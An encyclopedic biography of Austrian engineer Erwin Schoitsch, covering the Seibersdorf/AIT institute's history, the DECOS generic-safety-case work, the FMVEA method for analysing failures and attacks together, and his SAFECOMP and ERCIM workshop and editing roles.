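# Erwin Schoitsch: a career in dependable systems at Seibersdorf and the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology

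## Education, posts and honours, from Seibersdorf to AIT

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian engineer who works on computer systems that can injure people when they fail, such as those in cars, traffic control and factories. He has worked for more than fifty years at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, Austria's largest non-university research institute, and its predecessors. He retired in 2010 and has since worked for AIT as a freelancer, mainly bringing research results into technical standards and standards into research projects. Since the 1980s he has helped to write IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

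His employer started in 1956 as a nuclear research company and has changed its name three times. Older documents therefore list his affiliation as Seibersdorf or ARC, and newer ones list it as AIT, although he never changed employer.

### Dependability, functional safety and embedded systems

An embedded system is a computer that forms part of a larger device, such as a car's anti-lock brakes. Sensors measure how fast each wheel turns, and the computer compares the readings many times a second. When a wheel is about to lock under hard braking, the computer lowers the brake pressure on that wheel until it turns freely again. This happens too fast for the driver to check or correct it.

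Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably rely on such a system. The term covers several properties:

- Reliability: the brake computer runs for a long time without failing.
- Availability: it is working at the moment the driver needs it.
- Safety: it does not cause harm, even when a part of it breaks.
- Security: nobody can tamper with it, for instance by sending false messages over the car's internal network.
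- Maintainability: a garage can find a fault and repair it.

These properties can conflict, so an engineer who looks at only one can easily make another worse. A brake computer that switches itself off at the first doubtful sensor reading, leaving the driver with ordinary brakes, is safer than one that carries on with bad data, but it is also less available.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A computer that releases the brakes at the wrong moment is a failure of functional safety, while a mechanic burning a hand on a hot brake disc is a safety problem of another kind. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four grades, the safety integrity levels, according to how reliably each function must work.

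Software makes this harder. TÜV Rheinland's *An introduction to safety-critical software* explains that hardware wears out and fails at random, while software does not wear out and fails mostly because of systematic errors, meaning mistakes in the design. These are much harder to find and remove in software than in a hard-wired circuit because the design is more complex and more abstract. In the brake, a second identical computer protects the driver against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program, because both computers run the same program and will go wrong in the same situation. Engineers in this field therefore spend much of their effort on how people specify, write and check software, as well as on the finished product.

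### From a reactor centre to AIT

Seibersdorf lies about 35 kilometres south of Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes it as the place where Austria took its first steps towards a nuclear industry. Austria could do no work on atomic energy until the State Treaty of 1955 restored its independence. A year later, according to Austria-Forum's *Atomenergie*, the federal government and 52 public and private enterprises founded the Österreichische Studiengesellschaft für Atomenergie (SGAE), a company for the study of atomic energy. Its research reactor, ASTRA, began operating on 29 September 1960. The first institutes around the reactor covered physics, chemistry, metallurgy, biology and agriculture, radiation protection, and electronic engineering.

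Nuclear power was the centre's main business only briefly. *Von der Österreichischen Studiengesellschaft für Atomenergie zum Reaktorzentrum Seibersdorf* (Rößner, 2013), a history thesis at the University of Vienna, follows the company up to about 1970. The founders wanted Austrian industry to master reactor technology and eventually build its own reactors. Other countries developed power reactors so quickly that the plan lapsed, and Austrian firms took less interest in the research than the founders had expected. SGAE turned to international projects and contract research earlier than comparable centres abroad.

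The state owned most of SGAE, but the company also saw itself as a business that should earn money from its results. Rößner shows that during the 1960s SGAE came to need the income from commissions for urgent investments, and that this work took up much of its research capacity. Each institute planned its own programme one year ahead. By the mid-1960s critics were complaining publicly that the centre had no common research plan, and many well-qualified employees were leaving, apparently over pay. A reorganisation followed between 1969 and 1971.

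The decisive break came on 5 November 1978, when 50.4 per cent of voters in a national vote rejected the start-up of Austria's only nuclear power station, already completed at Zwentendorf. According to Austria-Forum's *Seibersdorf GmbH, Forschungszentrum*, Seibersdorf then became an institution for applied technology transfer and the largest centre for commissioned research in Austria. Its fields included industrial measurement and information processing. The ASTRA reactor kept running until 31 July 1999.

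The names changed along with the work. Seibersdorf Laboratories' *About us* gives the dates up to 2006, and AIT (2009) gives the last one.

| From | Name of the company |
|---|---|
| 15 May 1956 | Österreichische Studiengesellschaft für Atomenergie (SGAE) |
| 1980 | Österreichisches Forschungszentrum Seibersdorf |
| 2006 | ARC Austrian Research Centers GmbH |
| 15 June 2009 | AIT Austrian Institute of Technology GmbH |

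An Austrian Academy of Sciences library record lists *OEFZS-Berichte*, a series of reports that the centre published under its second name from 1980, which supports the date of the first name change. The abbreviation ARC is less useful for dating a document, because the similar form ARCS was already in use several years before 2006, including in staff e-mail addresses.

ARC lost 4 million euros in 2006 and 1.8 million in 2007, then made a profit of 4.5 million in 2008. In 2009 it was reorganised as well as renamed. The new company had five departments, including one for safety and security, and committed itself to technology that industry might use in five years or more. The federal ministry for transport, innovation and technology took 50.46 per cent of the shares and the Federation of Austrian Industries 49.54 per cent. The management was based in Vienna. Two subsidiaries stayed at Seibersdorf,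 one for laboratory services and one to treat and store radioactive material, so the old centre's nuclear work was no longer part of the research institute itself.

### Engineer at Seibersdorf and ARC

Schoitsch holds the title Dipl.-Ing. (*Diplom-Ingenieur*), which Austrian universities award to engineers at master's level. The subject, university and year of his degree are undocumented, as is the institute he first joined at Seibersdorf.

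His starting date is also uncertain. He had already passed fifty years of service when he was working on AIMS5.0, a European project on artificial intelligence in manufacturing. TU Wien's *Cyber-Physical Systems E191-01*, a project list from Vienna's technical university, dates that university's part in the project to 2024 and 2025. If Schoitsch's part fell in roughly the same years, he joined by about 1975, possibly well before. Either way, he began under SGAE, before the vote on Zwentendorf, and has worked under all four of the company's names.

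For decades he developed safety-related systems, both for industry and in research, which fits a centre funded largely by commissions. Little of his early work is publicly documented. *Erwin Schoitsch*, a publication list in the database CSAuthors, begins only in 1993, when he had been at Seibersdorf for at least about eighteen years. Such databases tend to cover older industrial work thinly, so the gap is weak evidence about what he was doing. ISBNLab's *Erwin Schoitsch Books*, a bookseller's listing and so not a strong source, includes a volume called *Mikroelektronik 87* under his name, along with the proceedings of a conference on computer safety held in Vienna in October 1996.

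His papers from the 1990s show his interests more clearly. The first listed paper, from 1993, concerns redundant processes, which are copies of a program that run side by side so that one can take over if another fails. In 1995 and 1996 he wrote about good practice in software development and about certification under ISO 9000, a family of standards for quality management. He subtitled the ISO 9000 paper "A user's view", which suggests that he knew certification from the side of those who go through it. In a 1998 paper he argued, judging by its title, for a "holistic" view of dependability in systems that rely heavily on software. Over these years the titles shift from a technique against hardware failure to how an organisation produces software that others can trust.

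He still took this broad view in the following decade. On 22 June 2004 he spoke to two working groups of the Austrian Computer Society, one on software quality and reliability and the other on IT security. The talk's German title, given in full in AIT's *Dependability* entry, describes safety and security in embedded systems as different worlds that meet.

basis wien's entry *Österreichisches Forschungszentrum Seibersdorf Ges.mbH*, last changed on 3 January 2002, gives Schoitsch's e-mail address as the contact for the whole research centre. This doesn't show that he held a central office there, since the entry belongs to a directory of exhibitions and events and he may only have handled one of them. An undated contact page from ERCIM, a European network of research institutes for informatics and mathematics, lists him in the Smart Systems division of Austrian Research Centers GmbH, at an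 address in Vienna. The company name suggests that the page dates from between 2006 and mid-2009. Smart Systems is the only division confirmed by a document from his time as an employee. Several of his papers from this period concern DECOS, a European project on dependable embedded components.

AIT's database is useful for the dates and titles of Schoitsch's earlier activities, but its unit names are a poor guide to the posts he held at the time. It lists a talk of 4 November 2003 (AIT's *Dependable Embedded Components and Software-intensive Systems (Luxembourg)*), a talk of June 2004 and a lecture course of 2015 under a unit called Assistive & Autonomous Systems. AIT did not yet exist under that name in 2003, and between the second talk and the course Schoitsch belonged to Smart Systems. AIT most likely added the unit names later, when it entered old activities into a new system.

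Alongside his job, he took on positions in professional bodies. He has been secretary general of the Austrian Association for Research in IT since 22 May 2001, according to AIT's entry *Austrian Association for Research in IT*.

### Retirement, freelance work and teaching

Schoitsch retired in 2010, after about 35 years or more at the company. It took the name AIT only in June 2009, so he was a regular employee under that name for less than two years. Since the name change, he has worked for AIT mostly as a freelancer.

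He is a *freier Dienstnehmer*, the Austrian term for a person who works for an organisation under a free service contract, with social insurance but more say over hours and place of work than an employee has. On this basis he has taken part in large European projects close to industry, such as AIMS5.0 and AI4CSM (on connected and shared vehicles), and in the Austrian project ADEX on automated driving. He works mainly on standardisation in each project, bringing in the requirements of existing standards and taking the results to the committees that write new ones.

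His publishing did not slow after he retired. CSAuthors lists at least 52 papers by him between 1993 and 2024, more than thirty of them from 2011 or later. But thirteen of these later items are contributions to *ERCIM News*, the magazine of the ERCIM network, and about half of those introduce the special theme of an issue. Many of the others are conference papers on the combined analysis of safety and security. He has also continued to edit. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as one of five editors of a 2020 volume of workshop papers on computer safety.

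From 30 September to 31 December 2015 he lectured at the University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien, in Vienna. AIT records the course under the title *Emerging and Converging Technologies Einführung*, an introduction to new technologies and how they merge with one another. Only this term is on record, so it is unclear whether he taught the course in other years. Between 2013 and 2015 he also published three contributions on teaching and training for dependable embedded systems at conferences of Euromicro, a European association for computer engineering. Two of them introduced special sessions on the topic, and the 2015 one included a training example from a European project.

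The most recent dated entries are from 2024. AIT's *ERCIM NEWS* entry for that year lists him as the magazine's local editor for Austria and a member of its editorial board. In September he took part in a workshop on dependable embedded systems in Florence, and AIT files this entry under another unit, Security & Communication Technologies.

The best-supported description of his present position is "freelancer for AIT, retired since 2010". AIT's entries list his role in each activity, such as lecturer, editor or board member, but no rank within the institute. "Senior scientist" and "advisor" are not documented titles, so "engineer" or "standardisation expert" is a safer short label. No prize or honour for him is known from AIT, the Austrian electrotechnical association OVE, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Austrian Computer Society, Euromicro or EWICS, the European workshop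 on industrial computer systems.

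## Research projects on certification and on combined safety and security analysis

In the 2000s Schoitsch worked on a way to argue the safety of a shared computer platform once and reuse that argument in many products. In the 2010s he contributed to a method for analyzing accidental failures and deliberate attacks together. Teams developed both methods, and his own contribution is easier to identify in the earlier work.

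### DECOS: many functions on a few computers

Carmakers used to add a separate computer for almost every new function. By 2008 an expensive car could contain up to 80 of them, according to *Integrating embedded systems* (2008), a news report on the European project DECOS (Dependable Embedded Components and Systems). Engineers call this a federated design. It is safer in one respect, because a fault in the door computer doesn't spread to the others. But Herzner, Schlager and colleagues point out in *Model based development of real time systems with the DECOS tool chain* (2008) that it also adds cost, weight and power consumption, and makes it hard for functions to share a sensor.

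DECOS set out to run many functions on a few computers. The programs then compete for the same processor time, memory, input and output connections, and network capacity (Strnad, 2008, *Validation of the DECOS encapsulated execution*). Some of these programs, such as the one controlling the brakes, can kill people if they fail. An otherwise harmless program, such as the one controlling the doors, becomes dangerous if it can take processor time away from the brake program. Without good evidence that the two are separate, an assessor has to examine the door program as strictly as the brake program, and much of the saving from sharing computers is lost.

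DECOS relies on time-triggered communication, in which all the computers share a common clock and each sends its messages at times the designers fixed in advance. A late or missing message therefore shows at once that something is wrong. DECOS required four basic services from the underlying network: messages that arrive on time, clocks that stay synchronised despite faults, strong isolation of faults, and agreement among the computers about which of them has failed. Several existing networks could supply these services. DECOS added a software layer on top that gives each application its own virtual network and a protected share of the processor.

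*DECOS* (Donhoffer and Schoitsch, 2003) announced the plan in January 2003, when ARC was still preparing the proposal with Hermann Kopetz of the Vienna University of Technology. Kopetz had already worked on such systems for more than twenty years, so the underlying theory was older than the project. A partner from Airbus summed up the commercial aim as "Aerospace Safety at Automotive Cost". Certification was a research area from the start. The official objective on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, links the reuse of already validated components to both design and certification.

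The project ran from 2004 to 2007, according to BME's *Dependable Embedded Components and Systems (DECOS)*, a page from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, one of the partners. It lasted 42 months, had 15 million euros in funding and involved 18 companies, among them Airbus, Audi, Fiat and Infineon. Manfred Gruber of ARC coordinated it and Schoitsch was his deputy. (Thomas Gruber, who appears below as a co-author, is a different person.)

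### The test bench and the generic safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer that writes one for each whole product has to argue the safety of a shared platform every time. In *Validation and Certification of Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2006), Schoitsch, Althammer and colleagues proposed writing a generic safety case for the DECOS platform. The safety case for each application would reuse its arguments and add only those particular to that application.

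The evidence comes from the DECOS test bench. Despite the name, this is mostly a framework of software tools and guidelines, with connections to physical test facilities at different sites. Engineers use it in roughly this order:

1. They take the models that describe the application independently of any hardware, together with its safety requirements.
2. They write a validation plan, or v-plan, which sets out the steps for checking those requirements.
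3. They pick methods and tools from a repository and carry out the plan, if necessary on a test facility elsewhere.
4. They use the results as evidence in the safety case.

The bench covered the whole route from model to finished system. To turn a model into a running program, DECOS software added the details of the platform, assigned each program to a computer, generated the connecting software and produced one file for each computer to load. A mistake at any stage could put a fault into a correct design, so the bench included checks on the transformations as well as on the models.

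Suppose a carmaker puts a brake program and a door program on the same DECOS computer, and the platform's supplier already has a generic safety case for it. The brake team can reuse that case for the platform if the case's assumptions hold in this car. The team still has to identify what can go wrong with the brakes and show that its own program responds correctly.

| The generic case argues that | The brake team must recheck that |
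|---|---|
| the door program cannot take the brake program's processor time or memory | the brake program always finishes within the time reserved for it in this car |
| every message arrives within a fixed maximum delay | that delay is short enough for braking |
| a fault in one computer does not spread to the others | this car uses the same hardware and network, and no more computers fail at once than the case allows for |
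| the platform meets a stated safety integrity level | the brakes do not need a higher level |

If the carmaker later adds adaptive headlights, the headlight team writes a new application case and cites the same generic one. But if the supplier changes the processor, it must revisit the generic case, and every team that relies on that case must recheck its own assumptions. Reuse also means that a mistake in the platform argument affects every product built on the platform.

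In *Security and Safety Considerations for the DECOS Core OS*, the DECOS engineers Wolf, Rosenblattl and Leiner similarly concluded that their core operating system can reach a high level of safety and security when the systems that use it are designed properly. Only the application team can meet that condition, though a generic case can make it explicit.

Schoitsch and three colleagues returned to the idea at the Euromicro conference in August 2009 with *The DECOS Concept on Generic Safety Cases* (2009). The subtitle calls the concept a step towards modular certification, which suggests they did not consider the problem solved. In a survey of related methods, *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) describes the DECOS contribution as a balance between reusable generic safety cases and cases for specific applications.

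The consortium tested its platform and tools on three demonstrators. The automotive demonstrator controlled adaptive lighting and door positioning. The industrial one suppressed vibrations during nano-imprinting, which presses extremely fine patterns into a surface. The aircraft demonstrator replaced the mechanical link that keeps the wing flaps in step with an all-electronic one, which Schoitsch called feasible but "a long-term proposition". Herzner and colleagues count all three as successful validations of the tools. However, these were the developers' own trials, and they tested whether the technology works, not whether a certification body would accept a generic safety case or how much money reusing one would save.

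Some results reached the market. TTTech, a Viennese partner, set out to sell a time-triggered form of Ethernet, and Esterel Technologies built a product from the tool work into its own software package. These products are the companies' work, and Schoitsch's technical contribution lies mainly in the test bench and the safety cases. He is the first of seven authors of the 2006 paper, ahead of Egbert Althammer, Henrik Eriksson, Jonny Vinter, László Gönczy, András Pataricza and György Csertán. Althammer is first author and Schoitsch second on the 2009 paper and on *An Open System for Dependable System Validation and Verification Support* (2007), which is also about the bench. The order of names is weak evidence of who did what, but it suggests that the two were central to a small group.

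### Adding attacks to failure analysis

Fault isolation protects a brake program from a faulty neighbouring program, but it does less against an attacker who sends well-formed, false messages, because nothing has broken. Schoitsch had argued since at least 2004 that engineers should treat safety and security together, and in 2014 he co-authored a method for doing so. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* presented it at SAFECOMP, the international conference on computer safety. Schoitsch was the last of four listed authors, after Christoph Schmittner and Thomas Gruber of AIT and Peter Puschner of the Vienna University of Technology.

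Failure mode and effects analysis goes back to the US Department of Defense in the 1950s. Engineers divide a system into components and list the ways each can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, they note the possible causes, the effect on the whole system, its severity and, where they can, how often it will happen. The 2014 paper keeps this procedure and adds a counterpart for attacks to each of its elements. The resulting method is called Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA).

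| Accidental failure | Attack |
|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability, and a "threat agent" who exploits it |
| Failure mode | Threat mode, such as impersonating a device or blocking a service |
| Failure effect | Threat effect |
| Probability of failure | Attack probability |

Attack probability is the sum of four scores, each from 1 to 3, so it ranges from 4 to 12. The scores cover the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily an attacker can reach the system, and how familiar its components are. The paper confusingly calls this last property "unusualness", even though standard components get the highest score because attackers know them well.

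The authors worked through an engine test stand in a factory. A measurement device takes readings from the engine and sends them to a local terminal. A remote computer also contacts the device over the mobile phone network to find out whether it needs maintenance. The first row of their table concerns the measurement device:

- **Threat mode:** an attacker pretends to be the device.
- **Vulnerability:** nothing verifies the device's identity, so someone with physical access to the device or its connection can intercept the communication.
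- **Effect:** the attacker sends false measurements during normal operation, and the system is no longer reliable.
- **Severity:** critical, because the factory might approve defective products or reject good ones.
- **System score:** 4, made up of 2 for a private network and 2 for components that anyone can buy.
- **Attacker score:** 4 for an insider (motivation 3, capabilities 1) and 3 for a hacker (motivation 1, capabilities 2).
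- **Attack probability:** 4 + 4 = 8 for the insider and 4 + 3 = 7 for the hacker.

The paper's text numbers the vulnerabilities differently, so by its numbering this row would be an attack over the mobile network. The table is more reliable here, because the score for a private network and the effect on the local terminal both fit an attack with physical access.

The remaining rows show why severity and probability need separate columns. Two attacks over the mobile network score 9 for an insider and 8 for a hacker, but they lead only to unnecessary maintenance or a stolen password, rated marginal and insignificant. The one catastrophic entry, which is the paper's best argument for analysing attacks and failures together, has the same attack probability as the false measurements. The attacker intercepts a change of settings and confirms it to the terminal, so the operator believes that the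 device has accepted it. The stand tilts engines to test their lubrication in curves, and a device running the wrong measuring cycle at that moment could destroy both engine and stand. An analysis of random faults could easily miss this, because a broken device is unlikely to send a convincing confirmation.

The scoring is less convincing. A hacker who would have to get into the factory before sending false measurements scores only one point below an insider who already works there. The paper states that the scores rest on assumptions about attacks, not on data, and the data it cites is thin. In one experiment, the security company Trend Micro set up decoys that looked like industrial control systems and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, but the paper advises against using such figures in calculations.

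They also had no way to convert an attack score into a failure rate. An engineer can therefore list a broken sensor and a forged reading side by side but cannot tell which is the greater risk, so the method only partly unifies the two fields. Like the original analysis, FMVEA considers one cause at a time and may overlook attacks that pass through several systems. It covers human attackers but not viruses, and its severity scale does not include privacy. The authors recommend it for a broad, qualitative look at a system early in its design.

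The engine stand is a worked example, and the published part of its table contains four attacks and no accidental failure. It shows that engineers can fill in the attack columns, but it does not show that they find more dangers this way than with two separate analyses. At the same conference, Schmittner, Ma and Smith (2014) applied the method to connected cars in *FMVEA for Safety and Security Analysis of Intelligent and Cooperative Vehicles*. Schoitsch did not co-author that paper. Schmittner is the first author of both papers, so he was probably the method's main developer.

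Both lines of work continued at AIT. AIT's undated brochure *Dependable Systems Engineering* lists FMVEA alongside WEFACT, a software tool that guides engineers through a standard's requirements and collects the evidence that they have met them. Schmittner, Althammer and Gruber cited the DECOS test bench when they described WEFACT in 2015, so the tool grew at least partly out of that earlier project.

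### COOPERS and the later projects

COOPERS was a European project on cooperative traffic management, in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange information. Schoitsch co-chaired a workshop in September 2007 that gave the project special attention, according to CORDIS's *DECOS/ERCIM Workshop 2007 on Dependable Embedded Systems* (2007). He also wrote two SAFECOMP papers on the subject with Thomas Gruber and Althammer, both listed in dblp's *Erwin Schoitsch*. The 2009 paper covers safety requirements from a human-interface perspective, and the 2010 paper covers methods for field tests. Given their subject and dates, the papers probably came out of COOPERS, but they are not evidence that he developed the traffic system itself.

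In the later projects AI4CSM, AIMS5.0 and ADEX, Schoitsch worked mainly on standards. AI4CSM introduced him as its standardisation expert at a conference in Vienna in January 2024. The project had a large consortium, and its partners developed the vehicle technology.

The 2014 paper on failure analysis had already identified a need for work on standards. It reported that safety standards contained little about attacks, most security standards were written for business computing, and no standard gave safety and security equal weight.

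## European networks and collaborators

Schoitsch has also worked for decades in EWICS TC7, ERCIM and Euromicro, European bodies that continue after individual research projects end. There he has mostly organised meetings and edited their proceedings. The best-documented part of this work is a yearly workshop on dependable systems, which he runs with Amund Skavhaug of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim.

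### What the three bodies do

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS) promotes programmable industrial systems through education, information exchange and the writing of standards and guidelines, according to CIPedia's *EWICS*. Its committee on reliability, safety and security, TC7, produced guidelines that Redmill collected in *Dependability of critical computer systems*.

TC7 founded the SAFECOMP conference in 1979, according to the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), and still helps to plan it. Planning slides in *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), from KTH, the conference's host university in Stockholm, include an EWICS meeting a year in advance about the organisers, the sponsors and the draft call for papers. The Stockholm conference and its workshops drew 198 people, half from academia and half from industry.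 The link to standards bodies is harder to measure because the attendance figures have no separate category for them, but ERCIM News (2025) lists them among the groups that exchange knowledge at SAFECOMP, and one of the three keynote speakers in Stockholm talked about European standards for AI.

ERCIM links research institutes, and specialists from different members meet in its working groups. ERCIM's *Member representation* lists fourteen members, including Inria in France, the Fraunhofer society in Germany and NTNU. In 2011 Austria's member was the Austrian Association for Research in IT (AARIT), which belongs to the Austrian Computer Society, according to ERCIM News (2011). Salzburg Research's *OCG-AARIT Konvent 2o1o* (2010) lists universities, industrial laboratories and individual researchers among AARIT's own members, so a company laboratory in Austria could reach ERCIM through AARIT.

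Euromicro is a non-profit association founded in 1973, when microprocessors were new. It mainly runs conferences on software and computer engineering, and the engineering association IEEE publishes the papers.

| Body | Schoitsch's documented office | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SAFECOMP, founded by EWICS TC7 | Member of the programme committee | 1999 |
| | Conference co-chair | 2017 |
| | Workshop chair | 2018 and 2022 |
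| ERCIM | Chair of the working group on dependable embedded systems | By 2009 (then "coordinator") |
| | Substitute for the Austrian representative | Undated list |
| AARIT | Secretary general | From 22 May 2001 |
| Euromicro | Co-chair of the joint conferences in Vienna | 2017 |

There is no record of him holding office in TC7 itself. Gerd Rabe of the German inspection company TÜV Nord chaired the committee in 1999, according to SAFECOMP's *About the Conference*, and Francesca Saglietti of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg chaired it in 2022, according to Fraunhofer IKS. His Euromicro post was also for one year's conferences, not for the association. AIT's *SAFECOMP 2023* also lists him as co-chair of the international programme committee in Toulouse. But AIT classifies that event as a workshop, and he edited only the workshop papers that year, so the post probably concerned the workshops.

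AIT's entry gives no end date for Schoitsch's AARIT post and also describes him as a board member. His title in ERCIM's list is "Senior Research Fellow, SBA Associate", although AIT records no rank for him. "SBA" probably refers to SBA Research, a Vienna research centre that now helps publish ERCIM's magazine.

### From working-group meetings to DECSoS

The ERCIM group originally met under the name "Dependable Software-intensive Embedded Systems". ERCIM's *Activities* lists a meeting at NTNU in June 2003 and later ones in Luxembourg, Málaga, Espoo and Louvain-la-Neuve up to October 2005. Schoitsch almost certainly gave his Luxembourg talk of 4 November 2003 at the group's meeting, which took place in the city that day.

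The group then began to hold open workshops. CORDIS's *Call for Papers* announced one for 29 August 2006 at the Euromicro conference near Dubrovnik, on subjects ranging from time-triggered systems to certification. Schoitsch reported that attendance was free because the DECOS project paid. According to ERCIM News (2007), the group was a partner in DECOS, responsible for publicising its results, and in 2007 it did so at six events, including a meeting on standardisation in Brussels.

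The group held its September 2007 workshop, which featured COOPERS, at SAFECOMP in Nuremberg, with Schoitsch and Skavhaug as chairs. It is the group's earliest documented workshop at SAFECOMP. Schoitsch told CORDIS that engineers have to use a risk assessment to find the best combination of safety, security, availability and the other properties for each application. The organisers date the start of the workshop series at SAFECOMP to 2006, which matches their numbering of Stockholm in 2025 as the 20th edition and Valencia in 2026 as the 21st. But the only 2006 workshop on record is the Euromicro one, so the count probably includes it.

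The workshop's name changed as its subject widened. In 2011 the organisers replaced "embedded systems" with "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers that sense and act on the physical world. NTNU's *DECSoS‘16* (2016) explains that they wanted to stress physics and an environment that engineers cannot fully predict. By 2014 they had added "systems-of-systems" and adopted the abbreviation DECSoS. A system of systems consists of separately run systems that work together for a time towards a larger goal. In cooperative traffic, for example, cars from several makers exchange messages with equipment that belongs to a road operator. This makes safety harder to argue, because no single manufacturer controls all the hardware and networks that a generic safety case like the DECOS one depends on.

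DECSoS has stayed small. Schoitsch counted 25 participants in Naples in 2011, when the main conference drew about 85, and 26 in Toulouse in 2013. The 2016 workshop in Trondheim had 14 presentations and more than 25 people, according to Schoitsch and Skavhaug. Many of the speakers came from European projects, which have to publicise their results, and the workshop is mainly a place where project teams hear about one another's unfinished work.

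The group has also held larger events. In April 2016 Schoitsch organised a day of 17 talks in Vienna on EMC², a large European project on embedded systems. The day was part of Cyber-Physical Systems Week, which drew more than 1,000 people.

### How a paper reaches the proceedings

SAFECOMP selects its workshops from proposals. According to SafeComp, prospective organisers for 2026 sent a proposal of two to three pages by 8 March to both the conference's address and Schoitsch's own, so he probably helped to handle the proposals for all the workshops.

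The DECSoS call in SafeComp's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems (DECSoS)* (2026) sets out the remaining steps:

1. Authors submit a paper of 6 to 12 pages by 4 May.
2. At least three reviewers read each paper. Schoitsch and Skavhaug lead the programme committee, whose members come from EWICS and ERCIM.
3. Authors hear the result on 18 May and send the final version by 8 June.
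4. They present the work on 22 September, the day before the main conference.
5. The publisher Springer prints the papers of all the workshops in a volume separate from the main proceedings.

Workshop reviewers thus have two weeks, while the main conference in 2025 allowed eight weeks between its deadline and its decisions. The workshops also apply a different standard, and Schoitsch (2016) wrote in a preface that they encouraged work in progress and topics that might cause controversy. DECSoS papers are peer-reviewed, but they are likely to report early results.

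### The 2026 programme

The final programme, SafeComp's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2026), contained ten papers in four sessions.

| Session | Papers | One of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Critical software assurance | 1 | Automatic analysis of programs that call themselves |
| Reliability and safety of complex, autonomous systems | 4 | Statistical tests of a person detector based on machine learning |
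| Cybersecurity | 3 | Turning a cybersecurity clause of the EU's AI Act into rules that software can apply |
| Offshore and maritime safety | 2 | Battery life of wireless vibration sensors |

The person detector shows why the field needs new methods. A factory robot may have to stop whenever someone comes near. Engineers can inspect a conventional stop circuit and trace how it reacts to each input. A detector that has learned from example images has no design they can read this way, so they have to estimate from tests how often it will miss a person, and then argue that the tests resemble the real factory.

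Three of the ten DECSoS titles mention AI or machine learning, and the organisers set aside half an hour for a discussion of functional safety and AI. Other workshops in Valencia also covered AI. SafeComp's *Program At-a-Glance* (2026) lists eight workshops, three of them with AI in their names. The call also listed a planned session on medical devices and health care, but the final programme has the maritime session instead, which includes a paper that Skavhaug co-wrote.

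EWICS TC7, ERCIM and six European projects (AIMS5.0, A-IQ Ready, PowerizeD, ShapeFuture, INSTAR and RobustifAI) co-hosted the workshop. All the projects except RobustifAI had also co-hosted in 2024, alongside AI4CSM and ADEX, according to SAFECOMP's *19th International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded and Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2024). None of the projects that co-hosted in 2016 remained. AIMS5.0, AI4CSM and ADEX are Schoitsch's own projects, so his paid project work overlaps with the workshop. How much money the co-hosts contribute, if any, is undocumented.

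### The SAFECOMP volumes and their editors

Schoitsch co-edited the workshop volume of the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security (SAFECOMP) every year from 2016 to 2025. He also edited the main proceedings alone in 1996 and 2010, when the conference met in Vienna, and with two others in 2017.

Schoitsch was one of five editors of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (Törngren, Bitsch and colleagues, 2025), which contains 43 papers chosen from 61 submissions, an acceptance rate of about 70 per cent. These figures come from AIT's record of *European Research and Innovation Projects in the Field of Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) and cover six workshops, including DECSoS. The number of DECSoS papers is not public, so its acceptance rate cannot be calculated. The 2025 conference, in Stockholm, had a record eight workshops,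 according to KTH (2025), so two of them have no papers in the volume. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024) contains 36 of the 64 papers submitted to four workshops, or 56 per cent.

Skavhaug is Schoitsch's closest documented partner in these networks. They have chaired the workshop together since at least 2007 and edited its 2013 proceedings. Skavhaug hosted SAFECOMP 2016 in Trondheim as general chair, and Schoitsch co-edited the workshop papers. Skavhaug has also presented his own research at the workshop, including a 2011 talk on modular software for drones.

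Only Schoitsch and Friedemann Bitsch worked on all ten workshop volumes, while most of the other editors changed with the host city. Schoitsch (2017) singled out Bitsch for thanks in that year's preface.

| Collaborator | Work with Schoitsch |
|---|---|
| Friedemann Bitsch, Thales | Publication chair and co-editor of all ten workshop volumes |
| Jérémie Guiochet, LAAS-CNRS | Workshop chair with him in 2022; co-editor in 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
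| Stefano Tonetta, Fondazione Bruno Kessler | Conference co-chair with him in 2017; co-editor in 2017 and 2023 |
| Mario Trapp, Fraunhofer IKS | Conference chair in 2022; co-editor in 2022 and 2024 |
| António Casimiro, University of Lisbon | General chair in 2020, when the pandemic forced the event online; co-editor that year |
| Barbara Gallina | Co-editor in 2018, 2024 and 2025 |
| Elena Troubitsyna | Co-editor in 2019 and 2025 |
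| Martin Törngren, KTH | Co-editor in 2025, when KTH was host |

### ERCIM News and the teaching sessions

In 2024, AIT listed Schoitsch as local editor for Austria and an editorial board member of *ERCIM News*. He has also introduced special themes of the magazine, including the one on cyber-physical systems in 2014, according to *Erwin Schoitsch*. His working group had earlier edited a theme on safety-critical software with ERCIM's group on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of programs. Cambridge University Press then asked for a book on the subject, and the two groups discussed it in Paris in May 2009 (Schoitsch, 2009). It is unclear whether the book ever appeared.

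*ERCIM News* also publishes the group's announcements and Schoitsch's reports on its workshops. Much of what is known about the group, including the attendance figures and the judgment that the Naples workshop was a success, therefore comes from the people who run it.

At Euromicro, Schoitsch and Skavhaug worked on how universities and companies teach dependable systems. The 2013 session in Santander had four talks, including one from the University of Mondragon in Spain that used component reuse in safety-critical systems as a teaching case, one from Magdeburg on teaching formal methods, and one by Schoitsch and Skavhaug on education and training across Europe. They chaired another session in Limassol in 2016, on how education and research can sustain innovation. For the 2017 conference in Vienna, they proposed a wider session that added standardisation to teaching and training.

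## Standards committees and public statements on AI

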